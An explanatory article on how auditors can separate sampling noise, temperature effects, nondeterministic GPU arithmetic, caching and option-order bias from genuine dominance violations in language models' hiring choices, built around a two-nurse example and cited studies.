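# Distinguishing sampling noise and order effects from genuine dominance violations by language models

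## What a dominance violation is and why one wrong choice proves little

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Many organisations now use these programs to make or recommend choices, such as which job applicants to interview. These choices are hard to check because most have no agreed right answer. If one applicant has more experience and another has better references, sensible recruiters will disagree about whom to hire.

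One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every relevant criterion and better on at least one. A model commits a dominance violation when it picks the dominated option or gives it the higher score. Many decision theorists treat respect for dominance as a minimum requirement of rational choice. Applying it doesn't require deciding how to trade one criterion against another, such as how many years of experience a good reference is worth, so people who weigh the criteria differently should still agree on which option is better.

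Dominance is useful to auditors because it can supply a correct answer when no known ranking is available. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, wanted to test hiring decisions but had no large set of résumés with a known correct ranking, so they built pairs in which one candidate dominates the other. They divide résumé contents into attributes that matter for the job and attributes that do not. A candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes, plus at least one more, should win. If a model is allowed to abstain and does so on such a pair, they count a milder error. Abstaining is not a dominance violation, because the model has not chosen the weaker candidate.

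### Two applicants for a nursing post

Suppose a hospital asks a model to pick the better of two applicants for one nursing post, based on their experience, certificates and references.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 6 | 4 |
| Certificates | 2 | 1 |
| References (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

Suppose option A dominates option B, but a model picks B and says it weighed everything together. We can ask whether this rationale, the reasons the model gives for its decision, could be true.

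Take "weighed" literally. Each criterion gets a weight of zero or more: w₁ for experience, w₂ for certificates, w₃ for references. The scores are then:

A = 6w₁ + 2w₂ + 4w₃

B = 4w₁ + 1w₂ + 4w₃

A − B = 2w₁ + w₂

Neither term in the last line can be negative, so A scores at least as high as B under every possible set of weights. The two applicants tie only if experience and certificates both have zero weight, so that only references count.

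A would never lose to B even if the weights changed at random with every call (one request to the model in a fresh context, yielding one answer). So indecision about which criterion matters most cannot explain a choice of B, and any randomness behind that choice must enter somewhere else.

Few decisions are literally sums. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) discusses the weighted sum alongside two cruder rules that psychologists use to describe human choice. Tallying picks the option that is ahead on more criteria, which here is A, by two to none. Take The Best goes through the criteria from most to least informative and picks the option that is ahead on the first one where the options differ. A and B tie on references and A is ahead on the other two criteria, so this rule picks A whatever the order of the criteria.

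These rules share monotonicity, the requirement that improving an option on a relevant criterion never makes its outcome worse. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write it as f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for any positive δ, where f is the score, z is the criterion, and x is everything else about the case, which stays fixed.

With that definition, the argument applies to any monotone rule, not only to sums. We can turn B into A in two steps, first raising experience from four years to six and then adding the second certificate. A monotone rule cannot lower the score at either step, so A scores at least as high as B. This is true even if each extra year counts for less than the one before, or if certificates matter only for nurses with at least five years of experience.

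A rule can rate the two applicants equally, though. If the hospital required only three years and one certificate, both would pass, and choosing between them by coin toss would break no rule. To rank B strictly above A, a fixed rule has to lower the score at one of the two steps.

Ordinary training can produce a stable rule that favours the weaker candidate. Wang and Gupta trained a small neural network, not a language model, on 19,064 records to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam from undergraduate grades and an admissions test score. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated one with a 2.7 grade average above one with 3.5. Overfitting where the data were sparse may have been the cause. The problem was not apparent from the network's test accuracy, which was 94.89%, compared with 94.97% for a model designed to rule out such penalties for better grades or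 scores.

### What "I weighed everything together" can excuse

Suppose a third applicant, C, has nine years, one certificate and references of 3 out of 5. C's lead over A is 3w₁ − w₂ − w₃, which is positive for some weights and negative for others. If the model prefers C for a post in a quiet clinic and A for one in intensive care, the two decisions may look erratic, but a defender can reply that the posts call for different weights. Most apparent inconsistencies between cases can be defended this way, but different weights cannot justify choosing B over A.

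In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that people find options harder to compare the more the comparison involves trade-offs, and easiest when one option dominates. In their model, a person receives a noisy signal about which option is better, and the signal is more precise when the trade-offs are smaller. In their experiments, people facing the same problem again were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently when the trade-offs were most complex than when they were simplest. If language models behaved the same way, their random error would be lowest on dominance pairs, but this would have to be tested on the models themselves.

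The excuse matters because people read rationales as evidence of how a decision came about. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish two easily confused properties: a rationale is plausible if it convinces a human reader and faithful if it reflects what determined the decision. "B's steady record and strong references suggest a good fit for the ward" is plausible, but it might have had nothing to do with the outcome.

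Researchers measure faithfulness through a model's observable behavior because they cannot directly compare its explanation with its internal process. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into the input and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. A faithful explanation mentions the factor if and only if the factor changed the decision.

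In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a broader standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In one example, a model assesses heart disease in two patients who differ only in age and gives different answers, so its explanation should mention age. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) apply a less demanding standard in *Can AI Judge You?*, their audit of hiring systems. They check whether the decision, assessments and stated reasons agree with one another and with the résumé, and they leave open whether the reasons describe the model's internal computation.

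Under Mayne and colleagues' test, an observer who believed the nursing rationale, that the model weighs experience, certificates and references and counts more of each as better, would predict A almost every time. If the model repeatedly chooses B, the prediction fails, and the stated criteria cannot be the whole explanation. A single choice of B would not show this. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that identical inputs can produce different outputs with different explanations, and they warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

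### What the test takes for granted

The argument against B rests on assumptions about the case as well as on arithmetic.

Calling a choice a dominance violation assumes that the stated criteria are complete. If candidate B speaks the language of most patients on the ward and candidate A does not, and this matters for the post, then A no longer dominates. Castleman and colleagues acknowledge that their division of attributes into relevant and irrelevant is an idealisation, and they present their results as estimates of validity rather than exact measurements.

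It also assumes that more of each criterion is better. An employer who worries about overqualified staff effectively gives experience a negative weight. With w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, the difference A − B is −1, so B is the correct choice. A machine could learn such a weight without anyone intending it. In Wang and Gupta's toy example, the training data for a résumé scorer contained age discrimination, and the fitted curve gave lower scores to candidates with very long careers.

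Treating a wrong choice as a genuine dominance violation also assumes that the model read the facts correctly, which requires the files to state them clearly. When Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of their generated pairs by hand, they discarded four for minor errors. In some of these, the altered skill appeared only in the résumé's summary. A model that misses such a difference has misread the file or been given a flawed one, but its way of judging nurses may still be sound.

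Even granting all this, a violation shows only roughly where the error is. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider people who challenge automated decisions, such as a refused loan, using a monotonicity rule of thumb: someone with a higher income should, all else equal, have a better chance. They conclude that a conflict between the rule and the model's behaviour shows there is an error somewhere near the case, but not that the disputed decision was wrong. The same limit applies to the nursing pair when the model scores each file separately. If A gets 70 and B gets 74, at least one score is wrong, but perhaps A deserved 78, or perhaps B deserved 66.

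### One choice of B and its possible causes

Suppose the assumptions hold, and the model answers "B". A stable rule that favours B would produce that answer. But a language model usually picks each next word at random from the likely candidates, weighted by their probabilities, so it may have picked B by chance. Small numerical differences between runs can also change a close decision. Or B's position in the prompt may have helped it, since Roy and colleagues found that the order of two résumés significantly alters which one a model selects. The answer would look the same in every case, and the rationale given with it might too.

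Variation of this kind is large enough to matter in current systems. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models score the same 572 CVs from 0 to 100 seven times. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 5.6% of the "fit" or "not fit" labels differed from the label that the same CV received most often, compared with 1.7% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Shortlists were less stable. In an average run, about 30% of the candidates in Luna's reference top fives dropped out, and 18% of those in Sol's, partly because coarse scores produced ties at the cut-off.

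Their figures suggest how often noise alone could put B ahead. Suppose that neither model tends to favour weaker nurses, that A's long-run average is five points above B's, and that the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. Luna's scores for a single CV had a standard deviation of 4.11 points, so the gap between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, and B scores higher in roughly one comparison in five. Sol's standard deviation was 1.43 points, so B scores higher in less than one comparison in a hundred.

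A single choice of B doesn't establish that the model follows a stable rule. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 dominance pairs, with error rates invented here for illustration. In ten pairs, a stable rule makes the model pick the weaker option in 90% of calls. In the other 990, the model slips in 3% of calls. One call per pair yields about nine wrong choices from the stable rule and about 30 from slips, so fewer than a quarter of the violations are the kind worth reporting. If the auditor publishes the most embarrassing of the 39, readers can't tell whether it came from the rule or from a slip.

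A second call helps if it changes the right part of the prompt. Repeating the identical prompt would filter out most random slips but preserve any advantage B got from its position. Swapping the applicants and asking once more leaves two possible causes for a disagreement, positional bias and randomness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scores models on how often their verdict changes when two answers swap places, and notes that this measure combines both effects.

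Tests that use a graded series instead of a pair have the same problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tracks how the rate of a response changes across escalation levels, and it corrects for the reversals that sampling would produce if the true rate were constant. By its formula, if the true rate is 50% at each of three levels and each level gets 20 independent answers, sampling alone would produce about 13 percentage points of reversal on average.

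For these reasons, a test should measure the violation rate, which is the probability that the model picks the dominated option under stated conditions. Those conditions include the model version, the exact wording, the order of the applicants and the sampling settings. A single answer, whether A or B, is one draw from that probability. A model that chose the weaker nurse in 30% of calls would still pass a single-call check 70% of the time.

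A system that always makes the same choice on the same input also has a violation rate, but on any one prompt that rate is either zero or 100%, so one call is enough to find out which. Reversing the order of the two applicants creates a different prompt, which requires a separate call. Laya, another model in Ul Haq and colleagues' study, returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text, and its score for each CV was the same in all seven runs.

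## How temperature and nondeterministic computation produce violations

A model that favours the stronger nurse, A, can still answer "B" through random word choice. How often this happens depends on how strongly it favours A and on the temperature, the setting that controls how far its word choices spread beyond the most probable one.

### From scores to a choice

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how a system picks each one. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

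P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The exponentials are positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The system then draws a pseudo-random number and uses it to pick a token, so a token with a probability of 20% is picked in about one draw in five.

In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service agent has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top move has a probability of 86.9% at a temperature of 0.5, 63.7% at 1 and 45.3% at 2. The ranking of the moves is the same at all three temperatures.

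Now suppose that a model must answer the nursing question with one token, "A" or "B", and that no other token has a noticeable probability. Ignore for the moment any effect of the order in which the applicants appear. The softmax formula then has only two terms:

P(B) = exp(z_B/T) / (exp(z_A/T) + exp(z_B/T))

Since A dominates B, this is the violation rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(z_B/T) gives:

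P(choose dominated) = 1 / (1 + exp(margin/T))

The margin z_A − z_B measures, in log-odds, how strongly the model leans toward the dominant option, A. At T = 1, a margin of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, because exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

| Margin | Violation rate at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 45.0% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 100% |
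| −2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so systems that offer this setting usually switch to greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token.

With a margin of 2, the model clearly favors the stronger nurse, but at T = 1 it picks the weaker one in about one call in eight. At T = 0.5 it does so in fewer than one call in fifty, and with greedy decoding it never does.

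A margin of −0.1 is close to indifference. At T = 1 the model picks B in 52.5% of calls, which is hard to tell from a coin toss, but at T = 0 it picks B every time. Twenty identical answers would look like a firm preference for the weaker nurse, and the auditor could not tell from them whether the margin was −0.1 or −2. A model with a margin of 0.1 would also pass every test at T = 0, even though it is almost indifferent between the two nurses.

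Temperature zero removes rare slips, but it also makes a near-tie look like a firm preference. Raising the temperature makes the answers vary again, which can reveal a preference that position bias has hidden, as the next section explains.

Repeated exam questions show the same pattern. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small model, was consistently wrong on 22% of questions at T = 0.3 but on only 7% at T = 1. Its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 61.6%, so many of the errors it repeated at the low temperature reflected only a weak preference for the wrong answer. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the share of consistently wrong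 answers fell only from 18% to 16%, which suggests that it preferred most of its wrong answers by a large margin.

Other settings, such as top-p sampling, can also remove slips. With top-p sampling, the system keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a total probability of p and draws only from those. Suppose the margin is 2 and top-p is 0.95. At T = 0.5, A alone has a probability of 98.2%, so the system discards B and the violation rate drops from 1.8% to zero. At T = 1, A has a probability of only 88.1%, so B stays in the draw and the rate remains 11.9%. An audit report that gives the temperature but not top-p therefore omits part of the test conditions.

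### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict, and the two-option formula doesn't describe them. Randomness enters at every token of the reasoning, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model continues. The violation rate is then an average over all the chains the model might write:

P(B) = Σ P(chain) × P(B | chain)

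Suppose a model starts by discussing A's longer experience in 30% of runs, A's extra certificate in another 30%, and B's steady record in the remaining 40%. Suppose also that the first two openings always lead it to choose A and the third always leads it to choose B. The table compares this model with one that answers in a single token and has the same violation rate at T = 1.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
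|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| Answers in one token | 40% | 31% | 0% |

At T = 1, the reasoning model picks A in most runs. Under greedy decoding, it always starts with the most probable opening, which is about B's record, and so always picks B. The most probable path may not end in the most frequent answer, because many less probable paths may lead to the same different answer. This can't happen with one-token answers, because a violation rate below 50% only falls as the temperature falls.

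When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final token doesn't measure how often the model chooses that answer across runs. Once the model has written that B's steady record makes B the safer choice, the token "B" may have a probability close to 100%, even if only 40% of runs contain that sentence.

Self-consistency exploits this difference by sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) cite the method's large gains on maths problems as a reason not to judge a model by one greedy chain.

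Majority voting helps much less when most runs make the same mistake. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had agents built on four models search documents to answer 200 questions, with ten runs per question at T = 0.7. Ten runs produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action tended to lead to a wrong answer. A reasoning model that keeps choosing the weaker nurse may likewise be making the same early mistake in nearly every run. Its violations would then recur from call to call even though the system draws every token at random.

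### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but on most servers the same prompt can still produce different answers because the token scores change slightly from one call to the next.

The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

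Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round coarsely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can then change a sum, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half that gap, so the total rounds up to about 1.008. If they are added to 1.0 one at a time, each result rounds back down to 1.0. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

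The order of addition changes because servers process requests in batches, and graphics processors (GPUs) divide the work differently depending on the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in its batch, the GPU splits it between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two expressions are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in the last digits. A model computes a huge number of such sums for every token.

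The batch depends on who else is using the service. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab says answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but according to the post, a model's computation typically contains no operation in which that order could affect the sum. Given exactly the same batch, the server would return the same answers. Users can't see the batch, so the variation looks random to them.

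Most of these differences disappear when the system picks the top token, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, two runs of the same prompt matched word for word until the next word could be "know" or "have". In one run, "know" led 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often began with hundreds of identical tokens but had little in common after the first mismatch. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, by msuiche, describes a similar result from the Thinking Machines team, who sent one prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters. They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. If the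 prompt had asked for a one-letter verdict at the start, all 1,000 verdicts would have been the same.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this can affect results. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across set-ups. In FP32, its accuracy did not vary. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.7 points. On a larger set of maths problems, the reasoning model's text differed between set-ups in over 90% of cases in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

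### Near-tied pairs and clear ones

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities to see which decisions are vulnerable to nondeterministic computation. They ran each test prompt 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 with other questions, using models from four companies and four types of GPU. Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at every probability level, so the difference comes from the softmax function, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

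If a change of batch adds 0.1 to the margin at T = 1, the two-option formula implies that the violation rate falls from 50% to 47.5% for a tied pair, from 11.9% to 10.9% for a pair with a margin of 2, and from 0.67% to 0.61% for a pair with a margin of 5. In each case, the random draw contributes far more variation to the answers than the change of batch does.

At T = 0, the same change either switches the answer or has no effect. Adding 0.1 to a margin of −0.05 switches the answer from B to A, but adding it to a margin of −2 leaves the answer as B.

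Variation grew with batch size in Fu and colleagues' tests, but Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so an auditor can't assume that either a quiet server or a busy one is safer.

*Same Request, Different Answer* is the most direct source on how large a margin has to be. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) concerns prefix caching, a shortcut in which a server keeps its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts the same way. Reusing them instead of recomputing them also changes the arithmetic slightly. The experiments compared the two methods at temperature zero, token by token, and recorded how far the top token had been ahead of the runner-up. These are the counts for a model with seven billion parameters and weights compressed to four bits:

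| Lead of the top token (log-odds) | Tokens | Tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

For a model that answers in one token, this lead is the size of the margin. If the nursing pair behaved like these tokens, the server's arithmetic could change the answer at a margin of 0.1 but would almost never change it at a margin of 2. Switching methods changed the lead by a median of 0.16 with weights compressed to four bits, compared with only 0.028 with 16-bit weights.

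Numerical variation is a plausible explanation for a violation only if the model was nearly undecided, which the auditor can't infer from the files. Two extra years and a certificate make the stronger candidate in the nursing pair clear to a human reader, but the model's margin could still be 0.05. The auditor can check the margin if the provider discloses token probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is.

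A large margin protects an answer less when the model reasons before giving it. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, about 0.6% of tokens had a lead below 0.1, which would mean around three near-ties in a rationale of 500 tokens. Any of them could change the text that follows, but most such changes leave the final answer the same. When the compressed model solved 500 school maths problems both with the cache and by recomputing, its text differed on 45% of them, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. The changes went both ways, with 459 correct answers with the cache and 453 after recomputing, a difference well within chance. On this evidence, numerical variation adds noise to a violation rate without pushing it consistently up or down.

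Hardware still matters when sampling is random, according to Yuan and colleagues, who also compared average scores at T = 0.7 across set-ups. On the larger maths set, with four runs per problem, the BF16 averages had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. It is uncertain how much of that variation came from rounding. On the 30 competition problems, with 64 runs each, one model's average varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which they attributed to the small number of problems and to chance.

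### What repeatable answers cost

Engineers can remove the dependence on the batch by fixing the order of addition. Batch-invariant kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU, split and add each row the same way whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines released a set of them with its post, and open-source server programs soon built on them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one such project. In 50 trials with randomly mixed batches, the SGLang server produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt in its ordinary mode and only one in deterministic mode.

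Kernels that make answers repeatable are slower because the GPU can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines' own post. Zhao and colleagues found that such kernels cut the number of tokens a server can produce per second by up to 74%. They can also slow down other users' requests. In Gond and colleagues' test, a server handling eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and output dropped to 415.

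Several groups have found methods that use less time or memory. Gond and colleagues generate tokens at full speed, recheck them in fixed-size blocks, and redo any that fail. More than half of requests needed no correction. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries while the model generates its answers. Their system produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for greedy runs, although it roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged.

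None of these methods guarantees the same answer on every setup. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the hardware, software and division of the model across GPUs stay the same. An auditor who tests a company's model through its public service usually can't install any of these methods.

A repeatable answer isn't necessarily more informative. If the margin is −0.01, fixing the order of addition makes the model choose B every time, but another equally legitimate order might have made it choose A every time. Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic inference more broadly, arguing that a model is a probability distribution over answers and that a single fixed output hides rare failures. They prefer distributional reproducibility, meaning that the frequencies of different answers stay stable even if individual answers don't. An auditor needs this property to measure a violation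 rate. Bitwise repetition is more useful for finding bugs or letting someone else verify a particular result.

Sampled answers can be reproducible. Each request in SGLang's deterministic mode can include a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random draws. The same prompt and seed then give the same answer even at T = 1, and a different seed gives a new draw. An auditor could publish 100 seeds with their 100 answers, and anyone with the same set-up could reproduce them all.

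### When repeated calls are not independent

Repeated calls measure a violation rate only if the answers are independent, meaning that once the rate is known, one answer doesn't help predict the next. Independence depends as much on the system that serves the model as on the model.

Reusing a seed can hide sampling noise. If a test script sends the same seed with every call to a deterministic server, 100 calls with the same prompt at T = 1 return the same draw 100 times. A service that caches its answers and reuses them for repeated prompts would have the same effect. Pinhanez and colleagues ran open models on their own machines partly because commercial services may use undisclosed caches.

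Prefix caching is harder to spot because the model still writes a new answer each time. In one experiment in *Same Request, Different Answer*, the compressed model answered 100 maths problems at temperature zero, twice without the cache and twice with it. Each method reproduced its own output exactly on all 100 problems, but the two methods produced different text on 43. With 16-bit weights, they differed on two. If an auditor sends the nursing prompt 20 times in a row to such a server, the first call may run without the cache and the other 19 with it. Nineteen matching answers would then be a single computation repeated, and a different first answer would look like a rare slip.

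Earlier requests can also affect a model's output. The same researchers ran 80 multi-step tasks twice on one server. With a second cache, which stores whole conversations, at its default setting, 31 of the 80 tasks went differently the second time. With that cache off, only one did. The requests were the same in both rounds, but the server had kept material from the first, which altered the arithmetic in the second.

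Mehta makes the common assumption that repeated runs are independent, and sets aside caching by the provider on the grounds that it affects only speed. These results show that this can be false at temperature zero. At the T = 0.7 that Mehta used, the effect is probably small, because each call still gets its own random draw. Even a shift of 0.16 in the margin, the median for the compressed model, would change a tied pair's violation rate only from 50% to about 44%, and a shift of 0.028 would change it by one percentage point.

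Shared batches have a similar effect. Twenty calls sent in the same second may be processed in the same batch and rounded the same way, while calls spread over a day are processed in many different batches. If two options are nearly tied, a model at temperature zero could choose A in all 20 calls of one burst and B in all 20 calls of the next, and either burst alone would look like a firm preference.

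A change in the model itself does more harm than any of these. Joshi and colleagues warn that providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name. If the violation rate is 2% for the first 50 calls and 10% for the next 50, after an update, the pooled rate of 6% is wrong for both versions. OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes on its side, but it promises only that outputs with a fixed seed will be "mostly consistent".

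## How the order of options and of the prompt produces violations

Unlike sampling noise and rounding, the order of the prompt stays the same from call to call. If a hospital's software always lists the weaker nurse, B, above the stronger nurse, A, repeated calls can't reveal any advantage B gets from being listed higher.

### A boost for one place in the list

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it stands in the prompt. One extra number adds it to the two-option formula. Suppose that coming first raises an applicant's log-odds by a fixed amount, the boost, whoever the applicant is. The margin doesn't include this boost. The violation rate then depends on the order:

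P(choose B, B first) = 1 / (1 + exp((margin − boost)/T))

P(choose B, B second) = 1 / (1 + exp((margin + boost)/T))

A model that favours the second place has a negative boost.

Statisticians have modeled order effects since at least 1977. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting language models that act as judges, cites work from that year by Davidson and Beaver that adds order effects to the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that one option beats the other.

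Take a margin of 1 and a boost of 1.5:

| Temperature | Violation rate, B first | Violation rate, B second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 22% | 39% |
| 1 | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At T = 1, the model picks the weaker nurse, B, in most calls when B is listed first and in about one call in thirteen when B is listed second. Without position bias, lowering the temperature would make this model err less often. Here it makes the model err more often when B is listed first, because the boost from being listed first outweighs the model's preference for the stronger nurse, which makes B the most likely choice.

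In the bottom row, the model always picked the option listed first. An auditor who shuffles the order without recording it, then pools the answers, sees B win half the time and may wrongly conclude that the model chooses at random. Sorting the same answers by order would reveal the order effect.

If neither rate is zero or 100%, the two together are enough to recover the margin and the boost. Write L₁ for the log-odds of a violation when B comes first, ln(p/(1 − p)), and L₂ for the log-odds when B comes second. Then:

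margin = −T × (L₁ + L₂)/2

boost = T × (L₁ − L₂)/2

The unrounded rates at T = 1 give L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = −2.5, so the margin is 1 and the boost is 1.5. At T = 0 the log-odds are infinite, and the auditor learns only that the boost is larger than the margin. If a model reasons before it answers, no single token determines its choice, so the margin and boost only summarise its behaviour.

### Reading the two violation rates together

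The pair of rates falls into one of four broad patterns. The examples assume T = 1.

| Violation rates in the two orders | Example (B first, B second) | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low in both | 5%, 1% (margin 4, boost 1) | The model prefers A wherever A stands, and slips occasionally |
| High in one only | 88%, 2% (margin 1, boost 3) | Position decides most calls |
| Middling in both | 50%, 40% (margin 0.2, boost 0.2) | The model is close to indifferent |
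| High in both | 98%, 88% (margin −3, boost 1) | The model prefers B wherever B stands |

A stable rule favouring the weaker nurse would produce high violation rates in both orders. In reasoning models, middling rates may also arise because some chains of reasoning open in a way that reliably leads to one nurse, while others open in a way that reliably leads to the other. Whether a rate counts as low depends on the error floor, which is the violation rate on pairs where the better option is obvious.

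A high violation rate in only one order doesn't rule out a preference for the weaker nurse. If the boost stays at 1.5 but the margin changes from 1 to −1, the model leans toward B, the weaker nurse. At T = 1 the violation rates become 92% with B first and 38% with B second, compared with 62% and 8% before. At T = 0 both models always choose the nurse who comes first, so an auditor who tests only at T = 0 can't tell a model that slightly prefers A from one that slightly prefers B.

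Averaging the two orders at T = 1 does separate the two models, since B wins 35% of calls with the first and 65% with the second. But the average understates how strong the preference is. Without position bias, a violation rate of 35% would mean a margin of 0.62, but the true margin is 1.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this error for models that judge pairs of answers. D is the share of choices for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second, when both are equally good. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, averaging over both orders multiplies a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D². A boost of 1.5 gives D = 0.64 and a factor of 0.60, close to the 0.62 in the example. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the factor is 0.36.

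The formula held up on real data. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position effect on one set of prompts, then measured the judge's sensitivity on another set, with and without a correction for position. The correction raised measured sensitivity for 14 of the 15 judges they could compare. Llama-4-Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67. So a judge that seems unable to tell good answers from bad may be able to tell them apart but still base much of its choice on position.

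The correction can't recover a preference that never affects the model's choices. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B saw the same pairs in both orders and chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments. Even with the correction, its estimated sensitivity on the second set of prompts was zero.

### When position breaks a tie and when it overturns a preference

Letting position decide between two applicants does little harm when a model has no preference, but otherwise it can make the model choose the applicant it prefers less. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to distinguish these two cases in *Fragile Preferences*.

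They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on two tasks. In one, the model chose the stronger of two résumés for a mechanical engineer, a registered nurse, a journalist or an estate agent. In the other, it chose the better wall colour for a child's room, a task with no names or genders that could affect the choice. Each task had four quality tiers, ranging from excellent to weak résumés and from colours such as pale turquoise to near-blacks. They compared only options from the same tier and ran every comparison in both orders.

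The table shows how often each model picked the first option at T = 1. A model without position bias would score 50% throughout.

| Task and model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
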